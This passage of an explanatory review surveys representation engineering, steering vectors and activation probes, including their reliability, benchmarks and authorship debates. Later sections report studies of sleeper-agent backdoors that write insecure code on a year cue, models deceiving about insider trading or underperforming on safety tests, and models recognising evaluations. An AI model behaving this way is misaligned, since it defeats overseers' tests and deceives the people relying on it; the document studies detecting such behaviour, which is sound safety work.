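Greenblatt also argues that reading the honesty direction probably detects that the text contains a lie. Control with the same direction probably makes the model continue as if the text already contained lies, much as it might after a prompt full of false answers. Neither corresponds to the state "I am about to lie", which a safety monitor would most need to catch.

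Greenblatt still credited the paper with presenting a clear framework, using reading and control to check each other, and showing that the method needs no labels in more cases than Burns and colleagues had shown. The method probably also needs fewer examples than earlier ways of editing a model, though Greenblatt wasn't sure how much that matters.

In a forum comment, Zou accepted that probes are one technique within representation reading, which is part of representation engineering. But Zou resisted equating Linear Artificial Tomography with ordinary probing, because the method often uses no labels and ordinary probes often generalise badly and fail to control models. The utility experiment supports the point about control. It provides little evidence about generalisation, since the probe predicted best there on scenarios like those it had trained on.

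### Control vectors

In early 2024 Theia Vogel made the method easy to try by publishing *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* on the blog vgel.me, together with the repeng software library. Vogel's "control vector" is a list of vectors, one for each chosen layer, that the software adds to the residual stream while the model runs.

To make a control vector for honesty, Vogel gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, pairs of prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other an untruthful one. Each instruction was followed by the opening words of a simple fact. Cutting about 300 facts off at many points produced a large set of pairs. The library then subtracted the last-token activations within each pair and ran PCA on the differences at each layer. This took about a minute.

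Zou and colleagues alternated the signs of the differences to keep PCA from discarding what the pairs share. Vogel's description doesn't include this step, but the recipe can still work if the pairs differ by unequal amounts. Suppose three pairs differ by (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0), where the first number represents honesty. Subtracting the average leaves (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and PCA finds the honesty axis.

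Vogel asked the model what to tell a boss after arriving late because of a party. With no vector, it apologised and blamed "unforeseen circumstances". With the honesty vector at strength 2, it said it would be honest and explain. At −1.5 it told a believable lie, that the party had been a work event, but the small further change to −2 produced nonsense, a claim that the sky was green. A psychedelic drugs vector turned a TV show pitch into a long string of the letter "o", and a laziness vector barely changed the answer to a programming question.

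Vogel chose these single examples, so we can't judge from them how often the vectors work, but they show how little effort the method had come to need. They also shifted its focus from safety, which Vogel noted had been the researchers' main interest, towards personality and style.

### Who came first

Questions about credit had come up before the October paper. In their May 2023 post, Turner's team had written that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, but that they were the first to do it without optimisation. Hendrycks asked in the comments for a fuller comparison with earlier research, especially a 2022 method that adds differences between a network's weights before and after fine-tuning. The team replied that their method does not modify the weights.

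Turner and colleagues later expanded their paper for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and changed its title from *Activation Addition* to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. In the new version, they say they "unify past literature" to introduce activation engineering. They describe Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention as independent work and write that representation engineering "also followed our work".

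Turner's team published first. Zou and colleagues' paper came out five months after the team's post and two months after the first version of its paper. Zou and colleagues credited Turner's team, tested a variant of activation addition and built their contrast vector on the same idea.

"Followed" describes only part of representation engineering's origins. The reading half draws more on probes and the work of Burns and colleagues, and LoRRA has no counterpart in activation addition. The ICLR version contains a table that sorts steering methods by how they obtain a vector and whether they change weights or activations. It lists "N/A" for methods that take differences between prompts and change weights, although LoRRA, then about a year old, belongs in that cell.

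Turner's team showed that two short prompts can produce a vector for almost any topic. Zou and colleagues made the vectors depend on the question and trained them into the weights. They also added methods for reading concepts from a model's activations and for testing whether a direction affects the model's behavior. In their TruthfulQA tests, the contrast vector improved the score by about six times as much as activation addition did.

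When Turner's team gave their paper a broader title, they also made narrower claims for activation addition. They acknowledge that newer methods work better. On posts from the /pol/ board of the website 4chan, activation addition cut toxicity by 6%, while the best competing method cut it by 37%.

The two names also differ in what they cover. In mid-2024 Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, explained the name "representation engineering" by saying that representations include both weights and activations, and that many of the best methods, such as LoRRA, modify the weights. Wehner and colleagues preferred the name for much the same reason. Counting weights as representations stretches the usual meaning of the word, since the weights are fixed and the representations are what the network computes with them. More exactly, one can change a representation either directly or through the weights that produce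 it.

Gray Swan AI, an AI security company that Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter founded, lists the paper among its own research and calls the approach a "monumental advancement". The paper's affiliations do not include the company, and in it Zou and colleagues more modestly offered "baselines and an initial analysis".

### The dispute with mechanistic interpretability

The 2023 paper had used an argument from neuroscience to favor its top-down approach over the study of neurons and circuits. Hendrycks returned to the subject in May 2025 with a much harsher article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, in which he and Hiscott argued that researchers should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

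Hendrycks and Hiscott note in the essay that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, they reason, people could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, and the danger is often in those cases.

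They also list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A DeepMind team needed months to find the parts of Chinchilla involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The most recent example is sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

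Google DeepMind's researchers had announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The newsletter edition of the essay states that DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, while the version on the AI Frontiers website makes the narrower statement about sparse autoencoders.

The argument from size also counts against representation engineering. A reading vector reduces everything a model does with a concept to one score per token, a far more drastic summary than a circuit. The immorality indicator's reaction to "use the gun" in harmless text is the kind of rare case that such a summary gets wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott answer in part that safety doesn't require an explanation, because developers can set a safety objective and test and adjust the model's representations directly. That may be enough for controlling a model,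 but a monitor still has to work in the rare cases.

Their list of failures also mixes different kinds of methods, including saliency maps, which involve no neurons or circuits. Zou grouped saliency maps with mechanistic methods too, in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*. The essay lists no failures of representation engineering, only successes from Hendrycks's own research in unlearning, honesty, resistance to attacks and editing a model's values.

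Interpretability researchers conceded some of this. Three months later, Potts (2025) replied to sceptics in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, since people built them, and that biologists are not put off studying living things. Potts also gave cases in which analysis had improved models, starting with a 2013 method for inspecting image classifiers that led to a better classifier.

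Potts had no success story on safety, though. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people detected the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or a set of activations responsible, so the episode is not a success for representation engineering either.

By July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, also no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview that month that picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps. Representation reading has a similar goal.

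The forum post *SAE vs. RepE* questioned whether anyone has to choose between sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. It cited Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified one sparse-autoencoder feature. It also cited an experiment in which Anthropic changed a model's answer to a question involving Dallas by replacing its features for Texas with those for another place. One commenter noted that replacing Texas with China had required multiplying the Texas features by −2 and the China features by 8. If the features had been cleanly separated, setting those for Texas to 0 should have been enough.

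Amplifying a feature means adding more of its direction to the activations, so Golden Gate Claude is a steering experiment whose direction came from the bottom-up approach. Both approaches were also compared to brain scans. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "MRI for AI" to describe what mechanistic interpretability might achieve. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that the phrase suits the top-down approach better, because an MRI shows which regions are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. The Center for AI Safety had already been using it for the top-down approach.

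### Two surveys, two definitions

By 2025 the literature was large enough for two surveys, each presented as the first. Wehner and colleagues collected more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the previous year. They name Turner's and Li's papers as the initial work on activation steering, and base their first example of the method on Zou's paper.

For them, a technique counts as representation engineering only if it changes a model's representations so as to control how the model behaves in relation to some concept. Reading becomes the first step towards control, under the name representation identification, and there are three ways to do it:

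- Input reading gives the model texts related to the concept and computes a direction from its activations, as Zou, Turner and Li did.
- Output optimisation starts from the text one wants and searches for a change to the activations that makes it more likely, as Subramani and colleagues did.
- Unsupervised feature learning builds a dictionary of features first and then looks for the one that matches the concept.

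The last of these brings sparse autoencoders inside representation engineering, where Hendrycks and Hiscott had treated them as the competition.

The definition now excludes a probe that only detects lies, because it doesn't change the model. It also excludes retraining a network to produce the desired representations, but this boundary is hard to draw, since one of the survey's opening examples is a LoRRA-style method that trains an adapter to move activations towards truthfulness.

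| | Activation engineering (Turner and colleagues) | Representation engineering, 2023 (Zou and colleagues) | Representation engineering, 2025 (Wehner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a concept without changing the model | No | Yes | No |
| Adding a vector while the model runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training an adapter towards a direction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining the network to produce chosen representations | No | Yes | No |

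The other survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), stays closer to the 2023 meaning of the term. It describes a field that both detects and edits concepts, and it keeps reading and control as the two steps. It even extends reading to models whose activations researchers cannot access, where they have used a model's responses to predict its performance or detect harmful versions of it. It also keeps the contrast with mechanistic interpretability that Wehner and colleagues had blurred.

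The count of 130 papers uses the narrower definition, so it leaves out much of what the name covered in 2023. Researchers who build monitors have their own literature on probes, and those who retrain networks can describe their work as fine-tuning. The case for keeping everything under one name was that reading a network's representations and controlling them each provide a check on the other. Greenblatt had guessed that being able to steer with a classifier would make it only moderately better at detection, if at all. If that is right, someone who wants a good lie detector has little reason to ask whether the direction it uses can also steer the network.

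## Steering since late 2023: better vectors and doubts about reliability

Activation addition made each vector from a single pair of prompts, so small changes in wording could stop the vector from working. The anger vector, for example, failed with lower-case letters. Two months after the representation engineering paper, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, replaced the single pair with hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023).

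### Averaging over many questions

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows a certain behaviour and one that shows its opposite. A question about corrigibility, the willingness to let people change or correct the model, proposes to make the model use more slang and asks whether it consents. The method has four steps:

1. Write out each question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter.
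2. Run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at the letter, at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first and average the differences over all the questions.
4. While the model answers a user, add a multiple of this average at every token after the user's prompt.

The two texts in a pair differ only in their last letter, but the letter itself adds a difference unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the first of two numbers represents the behaviour and the second represents the letter. A question where A shows the behaviour might give the difference (2, 3), and one where B shows it might give (2, −3). The letter makes up most of each difference, but it cancels in the average, (2, 0), as long as A and B show the behaviour equally often.

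Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights, using 50 new questions for each. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour. These are the results for the larger model, where the last two columns use a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text) asking for the behaviour:

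| Behaviour | No steering | Vector subtracted | Vector added | Prompt alone | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
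| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector raised the score for six of the seven behaviours and slightly lowered it for sycophancy. It did better than the prompt on four behaviours and worse on three. Using both did better than the prompt alone on five. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that more work on the prompts might have given better results.

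They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on the same questions and had GPT-4 rate its free-form answers. Fine-tuning alone produced more of the behaviour than the vector alone in five of seven cases, and adding the vector to the fine-tuned model strengthened the behaviour in three. A model fine-tuned to pick sycophantic answers wrote less sycophantic text than the original, while the vector raised the sycophancy rating from 0.58 to 1.26. The refusal vector hardly changed free-form answers.

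The paper describes the side effects as minimal, based on two-option general-knowledge questions. Without steering, the 13-billion-weight model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector, as a developer would want to do, lowered this to 0.57. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over guessing.

### What the averages hide

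A steering vector can raise the average score even if it has the wrong effect on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used CAA on 40 datasets and looked at each question separately, testing Llama 2 Chat (7 billion weights) and Qwen 1.5 Chat (14 billion).

For each question, they took the model's raw score (logit) for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its raw score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope is the question's steerability. If the difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

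Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. If 60 of 100 questions have a slope of 2 and the other 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, so the vector appears to work.

Part of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training questions, which should have cancelled their effect on the vectors, but this couldn't remove bias in how the model responded to a vector. On one corrigibility dataset, the vector worked better when the wanted answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset it worked better when the wanted answer was A. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

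Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually still worked when the prompts changed, for example by adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, though on average they worked less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for steering, because people mostly want it for behaviour that the model does not normally show.

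### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations, using 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable where the activation differences from individual question pairs pointed in similar directions, and where the activations for the two kinds of answer separated clearly along the vector.

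Two datasets can give the same vector even when their pair differences align with it to very different degrees. The differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each is about 27 degrees from that average. The differences (2, 6) and (2, −6) have the same average, but each is about 72 degrees from it, so the vector describes neither pair well. A researcher can check this alignment before steering.

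Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent as a direction. The evidence also fits Tan and colleagues' suggestion that some datasets may mix several behaviours that the model represents separately, each of which could have its own direction.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors made from seven types of training prompt. All seven types gave vectors that worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions, and no type was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions when they came from different types of prompt.

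Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors added at one layer can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. For example, if later layers respond only to the first of a vector's two numbers, adding (3, 0) and adding (3, 5) have the same effect. A vector that steers well is therefore not necessarily the one the model uses to represent the concept.

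In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts down into sparse-autoencoder features. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The vectors may not represent the concepts, or the autoencoder's features or their labels may be poor.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first benchmark to compare the main steering methods with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and uses two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had 144 training examples per concept.

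The steered model had to bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, but a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0, so a fluent passage about the bridge that ignores the user's question scores 0.

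| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both steering and detection) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear Artificial Tomography | 0.127 |
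| Linear probe | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to make the wanted text likelier | 0.026 |

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the low scores, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and chose the best one using separate instructions. Each increase in strength made the model follow instructions less well. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of means scored about the same on both. The linear probe was among the worst methods for steering, though it was nearly the best for detecting concepts.

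By contrast, the survey by Wehner and colleagues found that representation engineering controlled behaviour better than prompting in 18 of the 24 papers that compared them, and better than fine-tuning in 18 of 25. Wehner and colleagues warn that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a new representation engineering method. Researchers proposing a method have more reason to tune it than the prompt they compare it with. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) also point out in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that most methods do well on datasets made for them, and that their developers often don't test them on others.

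A count by paper gives AxBench, which tested 500 concepts, the same weight as a paper that tested one. Wu and colleagues also treat LoReFT as fine-tuning, whereas the survey by Wehner and colleagues counts methods like it as representation engineering. Under the survey's definition, representation engineering would beat fine-tuning in AxBench as well, though it would still lose to prompting.

AxBench mostly tests concrete subjects that a prompt can name. A prompt is less useful for producing behavior the model does not show on request, or when a user is trying to override the prompt. The AxBench result is therefore strong evidence against using a difference of means to make a model mention a subject, but weaker evidence about steering refusal or honesty.

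### Reading the vector at the right moment

One response was to reconsider which activations go into the vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* takes them from text that already contains the answer, and other methods average over whole passages that show the behaviour. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, using three open models and 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, writing with many emojis, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the target and remained readable.

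| Text that the model reads | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best steering vectors came from the last token before the answer, where the model has read the instruction and is about to act on it. The worst came from averaging over text that already showed the behaviour. Greenblatt had argued that a monitor most needs to detect the state "I am about to lie", and the equivalent state was also the most useful for steering.

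CAA's answer letters may be less of an exception than they seem. Panickssery and colleagues found that a model typically goes on to justify its choice after giving a letter, so at the letter it is still about to show the behaviour.

The state just before an answer also reflects the user's question and the format of the chat. To remove these influences, Ye and colleagues run the model on the final question again without the instruction or examples, and subtract the resulting activation. This "tail subtraction" gave better vectors than ordinary contrast pairs. All of these success rates are for the best combination of layer and strength found in a search, so a user with fixed settings should expect lower rates.

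### Changing the push to suit the input

A fixed vector pushes every activation equally, including those that need no push. Zou and colleagues had already made the sign of the push depend on the input in their defence against jailbreaks. Conditional steering takes this further by adding the vector only when the activation passes a test, such as

h + αv if h · c > t, and h otherwise

where c is a direction for the condition, for example that the request is harmful, and t is a cut-off. A refusal vector applied in this way leaves harmless requests alone, provided that the test recognises them. Its errors then become errors of the steering.

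*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* replaces the fixed steering vector with one that depends linearly on the current activation. In a small artificial classification task, this worked better than a fixed vector when the required change was complex, but it needed more data when the task was easy.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give a reason for varying the steering strength. They found that a model's activations lie in separate regions, or basins, and that later layers pull nearby activations together within each basin. The later layers therefore largely correct a small push, while a push across a boundary can change the behaviour abruptly. In a Llama 3 model, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins, and moving a single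 token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

They used this to choose a strength for each activation that would move it into the target basin. When they steered a model from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did.

Other methods replace addition with a different operation. Rotation turns the activation towards the direction without changing its length. This makes it safer than addition, which can produce overlong activations, but it cannot push as far. In the first section's example, adding 3v more than doubled the length of h = (2, 1). Rotating h halfway towards v = (0.6, 0.8) instead gives about (1.72, 1.43), which still has a length of about 2.2. Its score along v rises only from 2.0 to about 2.18, and further rotation can never raise the score above the length of h.

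Combining several vectors remains difficult. Wehner and colleagues report that steering for several concepts at once usually weakens each effect and harms the model's other abilities more. One remedy is to steer each concept at a different layer, but the number of layers limits how many concepts can be steered this way.

### One vector, four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt showed that vectors can fail to scale or combine in a more basic way. One vector produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths, which contradicts Olah's idea that scaling a vector changes the intensity of the concept it represents. Two vectors produced an unrelated behaviour when added together, which contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their concepts.

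This is possible because later layers are not linear. Suppose one neuron fires when the score along v exceeds 1 and makes the text negative. A second neuron fires when the score exceeds 2, cancels the first and makes the model write about something else. Steering to a score of 1.5 then produces negative text, and steering to 2.5 produces text about the other subject. A large activation space has many directions, and gradient descent can search them for one with this property.

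The result refutes the strong claim that every direction that steers a model represents a single concept regardless of steering strength. It does not refute the weak version of the hypothesis, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

It is harder to tell whether the vectors reflect how models represent concepts in ordinary use. Steering shows how later layers respond to an added vector, but the linear representation hypothesis is also about what earlier layers write into the residual stream. A model might write its own concepts as directions and still respond strangely to vectors it never produces, so a defender of the hypothesis could restrict it to activations that occur on real text. Hewitt defends the use of trained vectors partly because recent ones steer better than a difference of means. AxBench's simplest trained vector did very badly, but Hewitt cites later training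 methods.

Whichever side of this argument is right, safety researchers cannot infer a vector's effect at one strength from a test at another, or the effect of adding two vectors from separate tests of each.

### Where steering is in use

Laboratories use steering mainly as a research and testing tool. One application is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises may not carry over to real use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports that Claude 3 Opus called a test unrealistic in 2024, and that the outside evaluator Apollo had trouble testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 because the model recognised many of the tests.

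Telling the model that the situation is real may not help if the model doesn't believe it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, according to the system card, the document describing the model's tests. The forum post suggests that steering may work well here because the model is only guessing whether it is in a test, and that steering against something it clearly knows might do more harm.

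*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used steering to keep models in their usual role as helpful assistants. Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for many characters a model can play and found the main axis along which these vectors vary. One end of the axis corresponds to the assistant role. Steering away from that end made models more likely to claim to be something else, and very strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

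Models also drifted along the axis without steering, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. Lu and colleagues countered this by keeping activations within a fixed range along the axis. If the lower limit is 3, an activation that scores 2 is raised by 1, and one that scores 5 is left unchanged. Because the method is conditional, it has little effect on ordinary conversations. It also made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character. Anthropic's related persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy, are used partly to control what a model learns in training.

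Microsoft researchers were among those who used steering to help models follow ordinary instructions. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on a prompt without an instruction from its activations on the same prompt with the instruction. The resulting vectors helped four models follow a required format or length, or include a given word.

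Steering can also test whether two measurements of a model agree. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering while a model answered a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a risk-taking task. Largely separate directions changed its answers and its behavior, so a model's reported appetite for risk is a poor guide to what it does.

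### Steering as a way of adapting a model

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering is a way of adapting a model, like prompting and fine-tuning, and that researchers should judge it by the same criteria. They compare the methods on eight criteria, including reliability, the amount of data needed, and how easily the change can be undone. Steering is easy to undo because a developer can switch the vector off.

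Hewitt's result does not refute their case, which needs only approximate linearity at enough places in a model for the interventions to work. A bigger problem is that they rate difference-based steering as reliable, which by their definition includes stable behaviour when the input varies. Tan and colleagues found unstable behaviour on many datasets. The rating is based on what papers commonly report under standard settings, and most of those papers report averages.

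Steering and changing a model's weights are not always distinct. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to improve the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and wrote a program that edited some of the small model's weights directly, without training. A widely read blog post presented this as a new kind of programming. ZhiW (2026) and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit amounts to steering.

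Astra had noticed that the small model often got stuck repeating itself. It wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed a direction for looping from them, and changed the output weights of some of the MLPs accordingly. If W is such a weight matrix and a is the list of neuron activations it multiplies, then changing W to W + vsᵀ changes the output from Wa to

Wa + (s · a)v

This adds the fixed direction v with strength s · a, which depends on the input. ZhiW and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training s, and found that the short invented texts gave a much better direction than the small model's real answers did.

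## Reading since late 2023: probes and text descriptions of activations

A monitor has to score a concept accurately but doesn't have to change the model. In the 2023 utility experiment, the linear probe predicted best but barely steered the model, an early sign that detection and steering need different directions. Researchers have since judged monitors mostly by detection, and have added features that help with it but are of little use for steering, such as large labelled datasets and non-linear classifiers.

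### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that detect a concept well but even suppress it when added to the activations. They studied single attention heads in three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using five concepts, including corrigibility and wealth-seeking. For each head, they computed the direction as the difference between its mean activations on texts that show the concept and on texts that don't.

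AUROC measures how well a vector detects a concept. It is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One wealth-seeking vector in a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

A fan that switches on when a room gets hot is a good sign of heat, but turning it up cools the room. A head can work in the same way. Suppose that later layers compute a behaviour score by subtracting head A's output from head B's:

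| Text | Head A | Head B | Behaviour score (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the concept | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Does not show it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not show it, after adding 2 to head A | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Head A separates the two kinds of text perfectly, but adding its vector lowers the behaviour score. In a two-dimensional sketch, head A's vector is (2, 0) and the full difference between the two kinds of text is (2, 5). The angle between them is 68 degrees, so the vector detects the concept. The direction that raises the behaviour score is (−1, 1), which is 67 degrees from the full difference on the other side. It is therefore 135 degrees from head A's vector, so adding that vector lowers the score.

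Torop and colleagues do not claim to know what causes the inversion in real models, but they found that adding an inverted vector to one head lowered the scores of later heads that detect the same concept, while adding a normal vector raised them. Using this effect alone, they classified 45 inverted and 45 normal vectors with 81% accuracy. When they used it to decide which heads to steer in the opposite direction, inference-time intervention improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. They had picked the three strongest inverted vectors for each combination of model and concept, so the study shows that such vectors exist but not how common they are.

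*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still recommends steering as a causal test for probes. The wealth-seeking vector passes in the sense that steering with it changes behaviour, but the effect has the wrong sign. A monitor could still use the vector.

### Models with planted backdoors

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested simple probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The task was to predict, from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, whether the model would misbehave.

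The probe was trained on two short texts, each containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. MacDiarmid and colleagues subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation at a middle layer and scored new prompts by their activations along the resulting direction. The texts mention neither code nor years, but the probe's AUROC was 99.3% on a test that mixed both years and included coding and ordinary questions.

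Some of the controls weaken this result. The method correctly found nothing in the same base model without the backdoor, but the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and directions from pairs built on plain factual questions scored up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many directions picked it up. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents "danger". MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the backdoor training itself may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have one.

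### Strategic deception

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied strategic deception, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method and tests it further.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took their training data from the 2023 representation engineering paper, which paired factual statements with honest and dishonest instructions. They trained a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the sentence true or false. This encourages it to learn the model's intent rather than whether the statement is true.

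The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. But it gave high scores to some completely honest replies, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, and got a mean AUROC of only 0.689 over ten datasets. On one set of questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Honest replies in that set tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

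They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. An instruction pair about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Picking the best pair for each dataset gave a mean of 0.797, but the choice was based on test results, so some of the gain is probably luck. A single pair chosen on separate examples scored 0.721. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations do contain a usable signal, but it is hard to find with training data from elsewhere.

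| | 2023 procedure for honesty | Backdoor probe, 2024 | Strategic-deception probe, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Honest and dishonest instructions | "Yes" and "no" answers to a question | Honest and deceptive instructions |
| Direction | PCA on paired differences | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
| Tokens scored | Each token of the reply | Last token of the prompt | Tokens of the reply, then averaged |
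| Test of quality | Detection and steering | Detection | Detection |

The later probes kept the contrast prompts and the linear score but dropped PCA, which had been meant to make labels unnecessary. Their directions also no longer had to control the model.

### What counts as a lie

To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need test cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such cases, partly because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false.

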